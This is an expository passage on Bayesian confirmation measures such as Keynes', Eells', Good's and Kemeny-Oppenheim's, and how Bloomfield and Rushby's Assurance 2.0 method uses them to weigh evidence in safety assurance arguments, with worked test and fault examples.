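# Bayesian confirmation measures for weighing evidence in assurance arguments

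## Assurance arguments and degrees of belief

An assurance case combines evidence with a structured argument that a system has a stated property such as safety, security or reliability. Developers write one to justify putting the system into service, and independent assessors read it before agreeing to that. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists aerospace, railways, the car industry and healthcare among the fields that use assurance cases. The assurance argument is the part of the case that leads from observations, such as a set of test results, to a conclusion such as "the software is correct".

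Bayesian confirmation measures are formulas for how far an item of evidence supports a claim. Each combines a few probabilities into one number, which is positive when the evidence raises the probability of the claim, negative when it lowers it and zero when the evidence is irrelevant. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used the best-known measure in codebreaking during the Second World War, and philosophers of science have since proposed many others. Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, apply these measures to assurance cases in a method called Assurance 2.0. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presents it as a more rigorous form of existing practice.

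Assessors can evaluate assurance arguments qualitatively or quantitatively, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. Qualitative methods rely on expert judgement and a search for objections, while quantitative methods produce a number. Assessors can use confirmation measures either way, by estimating the probabilities or by comparing them without assigning numbers.

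### A small example

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates the use of evidence with part of a software case. A team writes tests from the software's requirements, runs them, and records which parts of the code the tests exercised. These records are the evidence for a first claim, that the tests reached a specified level of coverage. In aviation the level might be modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. A claim like this, which states only what the evidence literally shows, is called a measured claim.

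Test coverage matters to an assessor only for what follows from it. Here the useful claim, meaning what the team takes the evidence to mean for the system, is that the software contains no unreachable code. No test can exercise unreachable code, so if the tests exercised all the code, none of it is unreachable. Engineers regard unreachable code, such as debugging routines that the developers have disabled for normal operation, as hazardous because a fault can make it reachable, with unpredictable results.

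The inference holds only if the team measured coverage on the executable object code, the machine instructions that run, rather than on the source code. A compiler can add instructions that source code coverage leaves out. Assurance 2.0 records such a condition as a sideclaim attached to the inference step, and the sideclaim needs its own support.

A full case joins many fragments like this one into a tree with a single top claim. A common step divides a claim over a list, for instance by arguing that a system is safe because its designers have dealt with each hazard. The sideclaim is then that the list is complete and that the argument covers the hazards in combination as well as singly. A sideclaim is logically another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby treat it separately because doubts about an argument often turn out to be doubts about its conditions.

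Writing down the measured claim and the useful claim separately can also expose a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, retell a story from the Second World War in which the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because every plane in the sample had survived, the figures showed that a plane can withstand more damage to its fuselage than to its engine, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. The natural mistake was to take the measured claim to be that the fuselage suffers heavier damage, and the useful claim to be that armour there would save more planes.

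### Premises and deductions

Each step above the evidence in an Assurance 2.0 argument is deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the sideclaim and all the subclaims (the claims directly beneath it) are true. Many existing assurance cases use inductive steps, in which the subclaims only suggest that the parent claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt. To make the step deductive, someone must find the missing condition and write it down, usually as a sideclaim, and others can then challenge it.

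The form of such an argument is easy to check. A software tool can confirm that every branch ends in evidence or an acknowledged assumption, and that the claim each step delivers is exactly the claim the next step uses. These checks don't establish that the claims are true. An assessor can judge a reasoning step by thinking it through from knowledge of the system and the theory behind the step, but can't judge evidence this way, because a test record is an observation and no rule of logic leads from an observation to a sentence about software. Somebody has to judge whether the team tested the right version, whether its tools recorded coverage correctly, and whether the records would have looked any different if the claim had been false.

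Assurance 2.0 therefore treats the evidence steps as premises. Assessors weigh the evidence, and if it is strong enough, they accept the useful claim and reason deductively from it to the claims above. This puts most of the uncertainty at the bottom of the tree. Weighing evidence matters so much to the method because even flawless deductions give a conclusion no more certain than the premises.

The whole argument must meet the standard of indefeasibility, which Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, took from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. A justification is indefeasible when its authors have looked for doubts and answered them so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, provided that the authors have examined and deliberately accepted them.

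A defeater is a stated doubt that, if upheld, would undermine a claim, an item of evidence or a step in the argument. In the coverage example, a reviewer might object that the team's coverage tool reads only source code. Under the rules of Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, the claim "there is no unreachable code" then counts as unsupported until somebody investigates the objection, and so does everything higher in the argument that depends on that claim. If the investigation confirms the objection, the team must repair the argument and perhaps the software. If it does not, the team can keep the objection and its refutation on file for later reviewers with the same worry.

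Under the same rules, the useful claim counts as true in the argument if the evidence has a strongly positive confirmation measure, unsupported if the measure is near zero, and false if the measure is strongly negative, as with a failed test. This applies only if the measured claim and any sideclaims are true.

Writers sort defeaters by target, though their labels vary. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false, from undermining defeaters, which concern the reliability of evidence, and undercutting defeaters, which concern an inference. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) instead use "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify its claim. Searching for defeaters guards against confirmation bias, which is unrelated to confirmation measures and is the habit of reading information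 as favourable to what one already believes.

### Probability as degree of belief

An assessor who has accepted a claim may still be more or less sure of it. Bloomfield and Rushby express this as a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person believes the claim. A particular program either contains unreachable code or does not, so a probability of 0.95 describes the assessor's state of knowledge, not a frequency. The numbers must still obey the rules of probability, so someone who gives a claim 0.95 must give its negation, the counterclaim, 0.05.

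From here on, confidence means the probability an assessor gives a claim after considering the evidence. In the coverage example, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate it by multiplication. Suppose an assessor gives the useful claim a probability of 0.95 based on the coverage result, and gives the sideclaim about executable code 0.9. Confidence in the useful claim is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The measured claim adds no factor because it only describes the evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby take its probability to be 1. They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed its logical checks and its defeaters have been dealt with, and they regard the result as a supplement to those checks.

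The prior, P(C), is the probability of a claim C before the evidence E comes in. The posterior, P(C | E), is the probability afterwards, where the bar means "given". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how much the prior can matter, using the example of airliners, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If all one knows of a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run as long again without failure is about 50%. Reaching a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. But if the assessor was already 95% confident, because of how the engineers designed and checked the system, that it contained no critical faults, the same failure-free test makes it likely that the system will run ten times as long again without a critical failure. The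 improvement comes from the prior, which the developers have to justify with other kinds of evidence.

For calculation it helps to restate a probability as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

O(C) = P(C) / (1 − P(C))

A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, or 4 to 1, and a probability of 0.01 to odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

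P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

and the same rule applies to the counterclaim, written ¬C. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), the awkward quantity of how probable the evidence was overall, and leaves

O(C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)] × O(C)

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the fraction in brackets, which is the likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

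P(E | C), the probability of seeing a clean test report if the software is correct, is easy to confuse with P(C | E), the probability that the software is correct if the report is clean. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people often find P(E | C) easier to estimate because it concerns a concrete observation.

### A rare fault

Suppose that 1% of the units from a production line have a fault. A test always detects the fault when it is present, but also gives a positive result for 10% of sound units. If a unit tests positive, how probable is it that the unit is faulty?

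The claim is that this unit has the fault, and the prior odds of the claim are 1 to 99. A positive test result has probability 1 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The posterior odds are therefore 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9.2%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 units, 10 are faulty and all test positive, while 99 of the 990 sound units also test positive, so 10 of the 109 positive results come from faulty units.

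Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the medical version of this problem, in which a rare disease replaces the fault and most people give an answer far above 9%. The positive result is good evidence because it multiplies the odds of a fault by ten, but the prior is so low that a fault remains improbable. If half of all units were faulty, the same result would leave the inspector about 91% sure of a fault.

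Whether a second test would help depends on how its errors relate to those of the first. Two items of evidence are conditionally independent, given a claim, if someone who already knew the claim to be true would learn nothing about one item from the other. When this holds for both the claim and the counterclaim, the likelihood ratios multiply. A second positive result from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the odds from 10:99 to 100:99, a probability of just over 50%. But if the false positives come from a harmless quirk in some units that triggers the test every time, a unit that tested positive once will do so again whether or not it is faulty, and the probability stays at 9.2%.

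Software tests have the same problem when they share a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result passes. If the oracle accepts wrong outputs, a hundred passes may provide little more evidence than one. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who already have successful tests to seek a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it.

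Confidence in a claim can also be high when the evidence for it is weak. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the claim is that a test oracle is sound, and the evidence is that developers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. An assessor might well judge the posterior probability of the claim to be high. But the requirements have since changed slightly, and the old results do not show how the oracle handles the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worth nothing without further information about the oracle and the requirements.

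An assessor who starts at 95% and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 ends at about 95.8%, while the inspector in the rare-fault example goes from 1% to 9.2%. The assessor is far more confident than the inspector despite having learned far less from the evidence. The posterior alone does not show how much of someone's confidence came from the evidence and how much was there beforehand, and an assurance argument has to account for both.

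## Measuring support instead of belief

To find out how much an item of evidence added, an assessor can compare the probability of the claim afterwards with its probability beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two measures of this kind. One, which they trace to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

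The other, which the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed in 1982, is the difference between them:

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

If evidence raises the probability of a claim from 0.4 to 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and the ratio is 2. The Keynes measure is the logarithm of that ratio. Like the difference, it is 0 for irrelevant evidence, which leaves the probability unchanged and so gives a ratio of 1. It is positive when evidence raises the probability and negative when evidence lowers it. Any base works, and the figures below use base 10, in which doubling the probability scores 0.30.

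For either formula the assessor has to answer two questions: how probable is the claim now, and how probable was it before the evidence arrived? The second can be awkward, because somebody who has already read the test report has to imagine not having read it. Bloomfield and Rushby also give likelihood versions, in which the assessor judges the probability of the evidence. For the Keynes measure this is

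L-Keynes(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E)]

and for the Eells measure it is

L-Eells(C, E) = P(E | C) − P(E)

Here the questions are how probable a clean test report is if the software is correct, and how probable a clean report was overall, before anyone knew whether the software was correct. The overall figure is a weighted average,

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | ¬C) × P(¬C)

so it depends partly on how often faulty software would also produce a clean report.

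### Checking one judgement against another

The Keynes measure has the same value whichever pair of questions the assessor answers. The proof starts from the probability that the claim and the evidence are both true, which one can write in two ways:

P(C | E) × P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C)

Dividing both sides by P(C) × P(E) gives

P(C | E) / P(C) = P(E | C) / P(E)

The left side is the ratio in the Keynes measure and the right side is the ratio in its likelihood version, so their logarithms are equal. The two versions of the Eells measure differ in size. Subtracting 1 from each side of the last equation and multiplying by P(E) gives

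P(E | C) − P(E) = [P(C | E) − P(C)] × P(E) / P(C)

The two differences always have the same sign, but they are equal only if the evidence and the claim had the same prior probability or the evidence is irrelevant to the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the equality of the two Keynes formulas to catch inconsistent judgements. Suppose an assessor says that a clean test report raised the probability of correct software from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. The assessor also says that correct software would produce a clean report with probability 0.95, and that the overall probability of a clean report was 0.8. That ratio is about 1.19, so the answers can't all be right. By the weighted average above, if the overall probability was 0.8, faulty software must produce a clean report 65% of the time, and the posterior should be about 0.59. For the posterior to be 0.9, faulty software must produce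 a clean report only about 11% of the time. The assessor can now investigate how often these tests miss a fault.

The likelihood versions also show what sort of evidence to look for. Both are larger when P(E) is small, so the best evidence is something the assessor would not have expected unless the claim were true. The same reasoning applies to a second item, E2, when the assessor has already accepted a first item, E1. Bloomfield and Rushby write the probability that C, E1 and E2 are all true in two ways, as before, and obtain

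P(C | E2 ∧ E1) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C ∧ E1) / P(E2 | E1)

where ∧ means "and". The left side is the factor by which the second item raises the probability of the claim. It is large when the second item would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true.

Suppose a first set of passed tests has raised the probability of a claim to 0.6. A second set of similar tests would pass with probability 1 if the claim is true and 0.98 overall, so a pass raises the claim's probability only to about 0.61. A static analysis tool would report no errors with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.7 overall, so a clean result raises the claim's probability from 0.6 to about 0.81. The similar tests add little because the first set had already made their success almost certain.

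### Comparing the claim with its counterclaim

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its counterclaim. Two measures make that comparison directly. The first is Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the second comes from a 1952 paper by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

KO(C, E) = [P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)]

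Both measures require the assessor to judge how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. To make the second judgement, the assessor has to consider the case against the claim. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Kemeny-Oppenheim formula by P(E | ¬C) gives (L − 1) / (L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio. This value lies between −1 and 1 and increases with L, so the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure and Good's always rank items of evidence in the same order.

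Although the formula for Good's measure contains only probabilities of the evidence, it equals the change in the odds of the claim. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives

P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) = O(C | E) / O(C)

and taking logarithms gives

Good(C, E) = log [O(C | E) / O(C)] = log O(C | E) − log O(C)

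An assessor can therefore calculate Good's measure from the prior and posterior alone. Good (1979) pointed out in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that the weight of evidence for one hypothesis against another is the difference between two amounts of information, each with the same formula as L-Keynes. In the notation used here, Good(C, E) = L-Keynes(C, E) − L-Keynes(¬C, E).

Bloomfield and Rushby also mention Rudolf Carnap's 1962 measure, P(C ∧ E) − P(C) × P(E), and Tomoji Shogenji's, 1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C). The measures can rank the support from two items of evidence differently, but they all compare how probable a claim is with and without the evidence.

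### Two items of evidence

Suppose a project has two software modules. Item A is a clean rerun of an old test suite on a module engineers have trusted for years. The assessor gives the claim that this module is correct a prior of 0.95. A clean run has probability 0.98 if the module is correct and 0.49 if it is faulty, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Item B is a clean static analysis of a new module whose early versions had many faults. The prior that this module is correct is 0.20. A clean result has probability 0.96 if the module is correct and 0.06 if it is faulty, so the likelihood ratio is 16.

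For item A the prior odds are 19 to 1. Doubling them gives 38 to 1, a probability of about 0.974. For item B the prior odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying by 16 gives 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

| Quantity | What the assessor judges | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (the posterior) | How probable the claim is now | 0.974 | 0.800 |
| Keynes | How probable the claim is now and was before, or how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and overall | 0.011 | 0.602 |
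| Eells | How probable the claim is now and was before | 0.024 | 0.600 |
| Good | How probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false | 0.301 | 1.204 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | The same as for Good | 0.333 | 0.882 |

Item A ranks first by confidence, but item B ranks first by all four measures. The rankings are consistent because the old module is more likely to be correct, while the evidence about the new one is better.

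The decision to put a module into service depends on the posterior. If the project requires a probability of at least 0.95, the old module qualifies and the new one doesn't, despite the strong support from its static analysis. The measure of support is useful for deciding which evidence to pay for or to rest an argument on. Without the old test suite, the assessor's probability for the old module would fall only from 0.974 to 0.95, whereas without the static analysis, the probability for the new module would fall from 0.80 to 0.20.

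Support also matters to readers who don't share the assessor's prior. An independent reviewer who began with even odds for both modules would reach a probability of about 0.67 for the old one and 0.94 for the new one.

An argument that reports only the posterior doesn't show how much the evidence contributed to it. A reader who sees 0.974 next to a test suite will assume that the tests produced the figure, when the prior was already 0.95. The engineers may have good reasons for that prior, such as years of operation without a fault, but those reasons don't appear in the argument, so a reviewer can't raise a defeater against them. The prior may also come partly from earlier runs of the same suite, in which case the argument counts much of the same evidence twice.

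### Tests that faulty software also passes

Suppose a test starts the program and checks that its main window opens. Almost any version of the program would pass, including versions with serious faults. If the probability of a pass is 0.99 whether or not the software is correct, the likelihood ratio is 1. Good's measure, the Keynes measure, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure and the difference between prior and posterior are then all zero.

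A pass supports the claim that the software is correct only if faulty software would be less likely to pass, so that P(E | C) is higher than P(E | ¬C). This holds even if everyone expected the pass and correct software is nearly certain to pass. Confidence in the software doesn't add to the support from the pass, because that confidence came from somewhere else. Engineers who believe in a system can easily miss this, because every pass agrees with what they think and they may never ask what a faulty system would have done.

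Most real tests are somewhere in between. Suppose correct software always passes a test and faulty software passes it nine times in ten. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and raises an assessor's probability that the software is correct from 0.5 to about 0.53. A failure proves that the software is faulty, because correct software never fails the test. The test may therefore be well worth running to find faults, even though its passes add very little to an assurance case.

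### Bans, weight and firmness

The likelihood ratio is much older than assurance cases. Etz and Wagenmakers trace its use as a measure of evidence to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and note that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote of "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing arrived at the idea independently in 1940 or 1941, while working on German ciphers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good, his main statistical assistant there in 1941, recalled that Turing spoke of the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis, meaning the number by which evidence multiplies its odds. Good told Turing that this was essentially Bayes' theorem, and Turing tentatively agreed, according to Good's 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*.

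The codebreakers used logarithms so that they could add up the evidence. In Good's formulation, initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Turing called the base-10 unit a ban, after Banbury. The codebreakers recorded their scores on sheets printed there, in a procedure they called Banburismus. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, by analogy with the decibel. A deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive. At Bletchley he suggested recording scores in half-decibans, which saved much writing and eyestrain.

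Likelihood ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 correspond to about 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans. On this scale, item A adds 3 decibans to a prior of nearly 13, and item B adds 12 to a prior of −6.

Good's example is a die that may be loaded. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so each six doubles the odds of loading, which adds about 3 decibans. Any other number has probability 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts about 1 deciban. Four sixes in ten throws therefore give about 12 − 6 = 6 decibans in favour of loading. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the die was loaded, or −6 decibans, would end at about even odds.

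Turing found in 1940 or 1941 that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. For example, if the same die is fair, a throw gives a ratio of 2 one time in six and 4/5 the other five times, and 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Good used this result to check calculations.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) used "weight" in a different sense, to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument, whether that evidence supports the conclusion or counts against it. New relevant evidence can lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always increases the weight of the argument. In his example, one urn contains black and white balls in equal numbers and another contains them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the argument about the first urn has more weight because it rests on more evidence.

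Keynes's weight is different from both support and confidence. If a team runs a thousand more tests and one fails, the weight behind a conclusion about the software's correctness goes up, while confidence in the software goes down. Keynes was unsure how much the idea mattered in practice. Peden (2018) notes in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* that there is still no accepted way to formalise it. When Bloomfield and Rushby write of the weight of evidence, they mean support, which is Good's sense of the term. The formula they call Keynes' measure also measures support, despite its name.

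Philosophers had a similar problem with the word "confirm", which can mean that evidence makes a hypothesis probable or makes it more probable than before. In the preface to the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap called the first meaning firmness and the second increase in firmness. These correspond to confidence and support as used here. Good complained that using "degree of confirmation" for a probability had led philosophers into a "quagmire of confusion". He preferred "weight of evidence" partly because one can naturally say that the weight of evidence is against a hypothesis.

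### The two numbers in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 uses both numbers, at different stages. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) had already proposed using logic to assess whether an argument's reasoning steps were true, and probability to assess whether the evidence was strong enough to treat a claim as settled. For a single item of evidence, he suggested using some relation between the posterior and the prior, but did not choose a formula. A project could accept weaker evidence for a less critical system without damaging the logic, because the deductions above the evidence would stay the same.

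In the later method, an assessor weighs the evidence first. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend starting with the Keynes measure, because its two forms allow the consistency check described above, and then considering counterclaims with a measure such as Good's. Clarissa, the prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, lets users attach a measure to an evidence step and mark the step as accepted once they judge that the weight passes a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against treating a numerical score as a rigid test. They expect most assessors to think qualitatively about prior beliefs and counterclaims, and to use numerical experiments to sharpen that judgement or choose a threshold.

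Turing showed that the likelihood ratio for a false claim averages 1. Since the ratio can't be negative, an assessor who demands at least 16 has at most a 1 in 16 chance of accepting a planned test's result as evidence for a false claim. This limit holds only if the probabilities in the ratio are right and the team doesn't keep running new tests until one passes.

Accepting evidence is a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't distinguish a claim that barely passed from one that passed easily. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a project lowers its threshold and collects less evidence, the argument can remain logically sound although everyone should be less sure of the conclusion. They therefore use the posterior for the next stage. In their December 2025 report, they take the measured claim as E and the useful claim as C, and use a confirmation measure to check that the evidence discriminates.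 After accepting the evidence, they multiply the posterior by confidence in the sideclaim, as in the coverage example, and carry the result up to the next step of the argument using one of several methods of combination. They don't carry the confirmation measure forward. Unlike that measure, the posterior has to be an actual numerical estimate.

Suppose a project sets its threshold at a likelihood ratio of 10. Item B passes, so its claim counts as true in the logical argument. If the assessor gives the sideclaim 0.9, the confidence passed up the argument is 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. If that is too low for the purpose, the team would look for more evidence about the new module. A second, independent item with a ratio of 16 would raise the posterior from 0.80 to about 0.985.

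Item A fails, so its claim counts as unsupported even though the assessor is 97% sure of it. The team has to document whatever justified the prior of 0.95 and present it as evidence. An assessor can then weigh the operating record, for example, against the opinion someone would have held without it. This lets a reviewer examine the real reasons for trusting the module, though it may seem pedantic when nobody doubts it.

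Evidence can meet the support threshold while the posterior probability of the claim remains low. The positive test in the rare-fault example had a likelihood ratio of 10, so it would pass, yet the probability that the unit was faulty was only 9.2%. A project that looked only at support would treat a probably false claim as established. It can catch this error by calculating the posterior and comparing it with the probability the decision requires.

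The threshold also does not remove the influence of the prior. Two assessors who agree that an item has a likelihood ratio of 16, but start from priors of 0.20 and 0.95, will both accept it and then pass posteriors of 0.80 and 0.997 up the argument. The measure keeps worthless evidence out of the argument, but the assessors still have to defend their priors.

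## Theoretical arguments over which measure to use

Confirmation measures always give the same answer on whether evidence supports a claim, but they can differ on how much. Suppose one test report raises an assessor's probability for a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, and another raises the probability of a different claim from 0.9 to 0.99. The first report scores higher on the Eells measure (0.40 against 0.09) and on the Keynes measure, which is based on the ratio of the new probability to the old (1.8 against 1.1). The second report scores higher on Good's measure, because it multiplies the odds by 11 (from 9 to 99), while the first multiplies them by 9 (from 1 to 9).

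Either ranking can be reasonable. If someone will lose a fixed sum if the claim is false, the Eells measure gives the fall in their expected loss, which is 40% of the sum for the first report and 9% for the second. But the second report cuts the probability that the claim is false by a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 0.01, while the first cuts it by a factor of five. An engineer who needs a very low probability of failure will care more about the factor by which a report reduces it.

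Taroni and colleagues (2021, *Law, Probability and Risk*), writing about forensic evidence, repeat a similar example from David Schum's work on evidence. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.526 and a rise from 0.9 to 0.989 both multiply the odds by 10, but the first is a difference of 0.426 and the second a difference of 0.089. Schum thought differences between probabilities were very misleading because a change that looks trivial near certainty can be a large change in odds.

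An argument about confirmation can be valid under one measure and invalid under another, which philosophers call the problem of measure sensitivity. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, surveyed arguments from the philosophy of science and found that many depend on the choice of measure, though this is usually left unstated. Brössel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, considered more measures and found that none makes all the important arguments valid. One possible response is pluralism, the view that there is more than one notion of confirmation. An assurance team that sets a numerical threshold for evidence has the same problem, because the threshold means something different for each measure.

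### The ceiling on Keynes' measure

Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio P(C | E) / P(C) cannot exceed 1 / P(C). The Keynes measure therefore has a maximum of log [1 / P(C)], which falls as the prior rises. The largest possible ratio is 2 for a prior of 0.5, about 1.11 for a prior of 0.9 and about 1.05 for a prior of 0.95. With base-10 logarithms, proof of a claim that an assessor already gives a probability of 0.95 scores only 0.022, while weak evidence that raises another claim's probability from 0.20 to 0.22 scores 0.041.

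If a project requires a posterior-to-prior ratio of at least 1.5 to accept evidence, no evidence can qualify for a claim with a prior above two thirds. Such priors are common in assurance because engineers design systems to make their safety claims true, and assessors usually know a good deal about the design before they see the test results.

Presenting the reasons for a high prior as evidence, as with the old module, avoids the ceiling only for the first item of evidence. Once that item has raised the claim's probability to 0.9, the second can multiply it by no more than 1.11, however good it is. The Eells measure has a similar ceiling, 1 − P(C). Good's measure has no ceiling, and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the evidence proves the claim, whatever the prior was.

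### Symmetry

Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson proposed in 2002 that philosophers compare measures by checking how each one changes when the evidence and the claim are exchanged, or when one of them is negated. Taroni and colleagues apply these tests to a card drawn from a full deck, where the evidence is that the card is the seven of spades and the claim is that it is black.

Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that a card is black only doubles the probability that it is the seven of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. A measure of support should therefore give different values for the two directions. Good's measure does, because its likelihood ratio is infinite in the first direction and 2.04 in the second. The ratio in the Keynes measure is 2 in both directions, because P(claim | evidence)/P(claim) always equals P(evidence | claim)/P(evidence). This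 equality lets an assessor check one pair of Keynes judgements against the other, but it also prevents the measure from distinguishing the two directions.

Learning that a card is the seven of spades raises the probability that it is black from 0.5 to 1, while learning that it is not the seven of spades lowers that probability only to about 0.49. The support from the first observation should therefore differ in size from the loss of support from the second. Software tests often behave like this, as when a pass means little and a failure is decisive. Carnap's measure, however, gives the two card observations equal and opposite scores, 1/104 and −1/104, and L-Eells does the same with 1/52 and −1/52.

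Negating the claim, by contrast, should change only the sign of the value, because whatever supports "the code is correct" ought to count equally against "the code is faulty". The Eells, Good and Kemeny-Oppenheim measures satisfy this condition, but the Keynes measure does not. If the report raises the probability of the claim from 0.9 to 0.99, the Keynes measure gives the claim a score of 0.041. The probability of the counterclaim falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which scores −1, about 24 times as large in magnitude. A team using this measure would get a far more impressive number by asking how strongly the report counts against a fault than by asking how strongly it supports correctness.

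These tests count against the Keynes, Carnap and L-Eells measures, but they don't help in choosing between the Eells and Good measures, which both pass every test.

### Irrelevant evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby reject Carnap's measure because people can manipulate it with irrelevant evidence. In the new module example, the prior probability that the module is correct was 0.20, and the clean static analysis had a likelihood ratio of 16. The probability that the module is correct and the analysis is clean is 0.192, and the overall probability of a clean analysis is 0.24, so Carnap's measure is 0.192 − 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.144. If an engineer then tosses a coin and adds "heads" to the report, this irrelevant result halves both 0.192 and 0.24, and the score drops to 0.072. A team could also shrink the negative score of a failed test towards zero by reporting the failure together with enough irrelevant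 detail.

L-Eells has this fault too. To avoid it, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer measures that depend only on the prior and the posterior, which a coin toss does not alter. Such a measure should rise with the posterior and fall with the prior. The Keynes, Eells, Good and Kemeny-Oppenheim measures all meet these conditions.

Taroni and colleagues go further and present a proof, which they take from Good, that the value of evidence must be a function of the likelihood ratio. Write x for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and y for its probability if the claim is false, and suppose the value of the evidence is some function f(x, y). Add an irrelevant observation that has probability θ either way. The two probabilities become θx and θy, and since the extra observation is irrelevant, the value must stay the same:

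f(θx, θy) = f(x, y) for every θ between 0 and 1

The sum, difference and product of x and y all change with θ, but the quotient x/y does not, so f can only be a function of x/y. They conclude that there can be no controversy about using the likelihood ratio, which they call the Bayes factor, in court.

The proof is mathematically correct, but its first step assumes that the value depends only on x and y, which leaves out the prior. The Keynes measure passes the same test, because θ also cancels from P(E | C) / P(E), but it depends on the prior through P(E). So the proof won't persuade anyone who thinks support should depend on what the assessor believed beforehand.

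Courts have a practical reason to use a measure that leaves out the prior. The forensic scientist reports on the trace evidence, and the judge or jury decides how probable guilt was without it. Aitken, Taroni and Bozza (2024), in *The role of the Bayes factor in the evaluation of evidence*, say that recommended standards in different disciplines largely support the Bayes factor for forensic evidence. The same argument applies to assurance when a test team supplies evidence to an independent assessor, but it is weaker when the same people judge both the evidence and the prior.

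### Proof as the upper limit

A proof of one claim seems no weaker than a proof of another, so it is natural to ask that every proof should get the same, maximal score, and every refutation the same minimal one. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, build on this idea, treating confirmation as an extension of deductive logic, as Carnap had. The Eells measure fails the requirement because a proof scores 1 − P(C). Dividing by that amount repairs it and gives their measure Z. For evidence that raises the probability of the claim,

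Z(C, E) = [P(C | E) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

When evidence raises the probability of a claim C, Z is the increase divided by 1 − P(C), the largest increase possible. When evidence lowers the probability, Z is the change divided by P(C), so evidence that refutes C scores −1. Z is 0.8 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.9 for a rise from 0.9 to 0.99, so, like Good's measure, it ranks the second rise higher.

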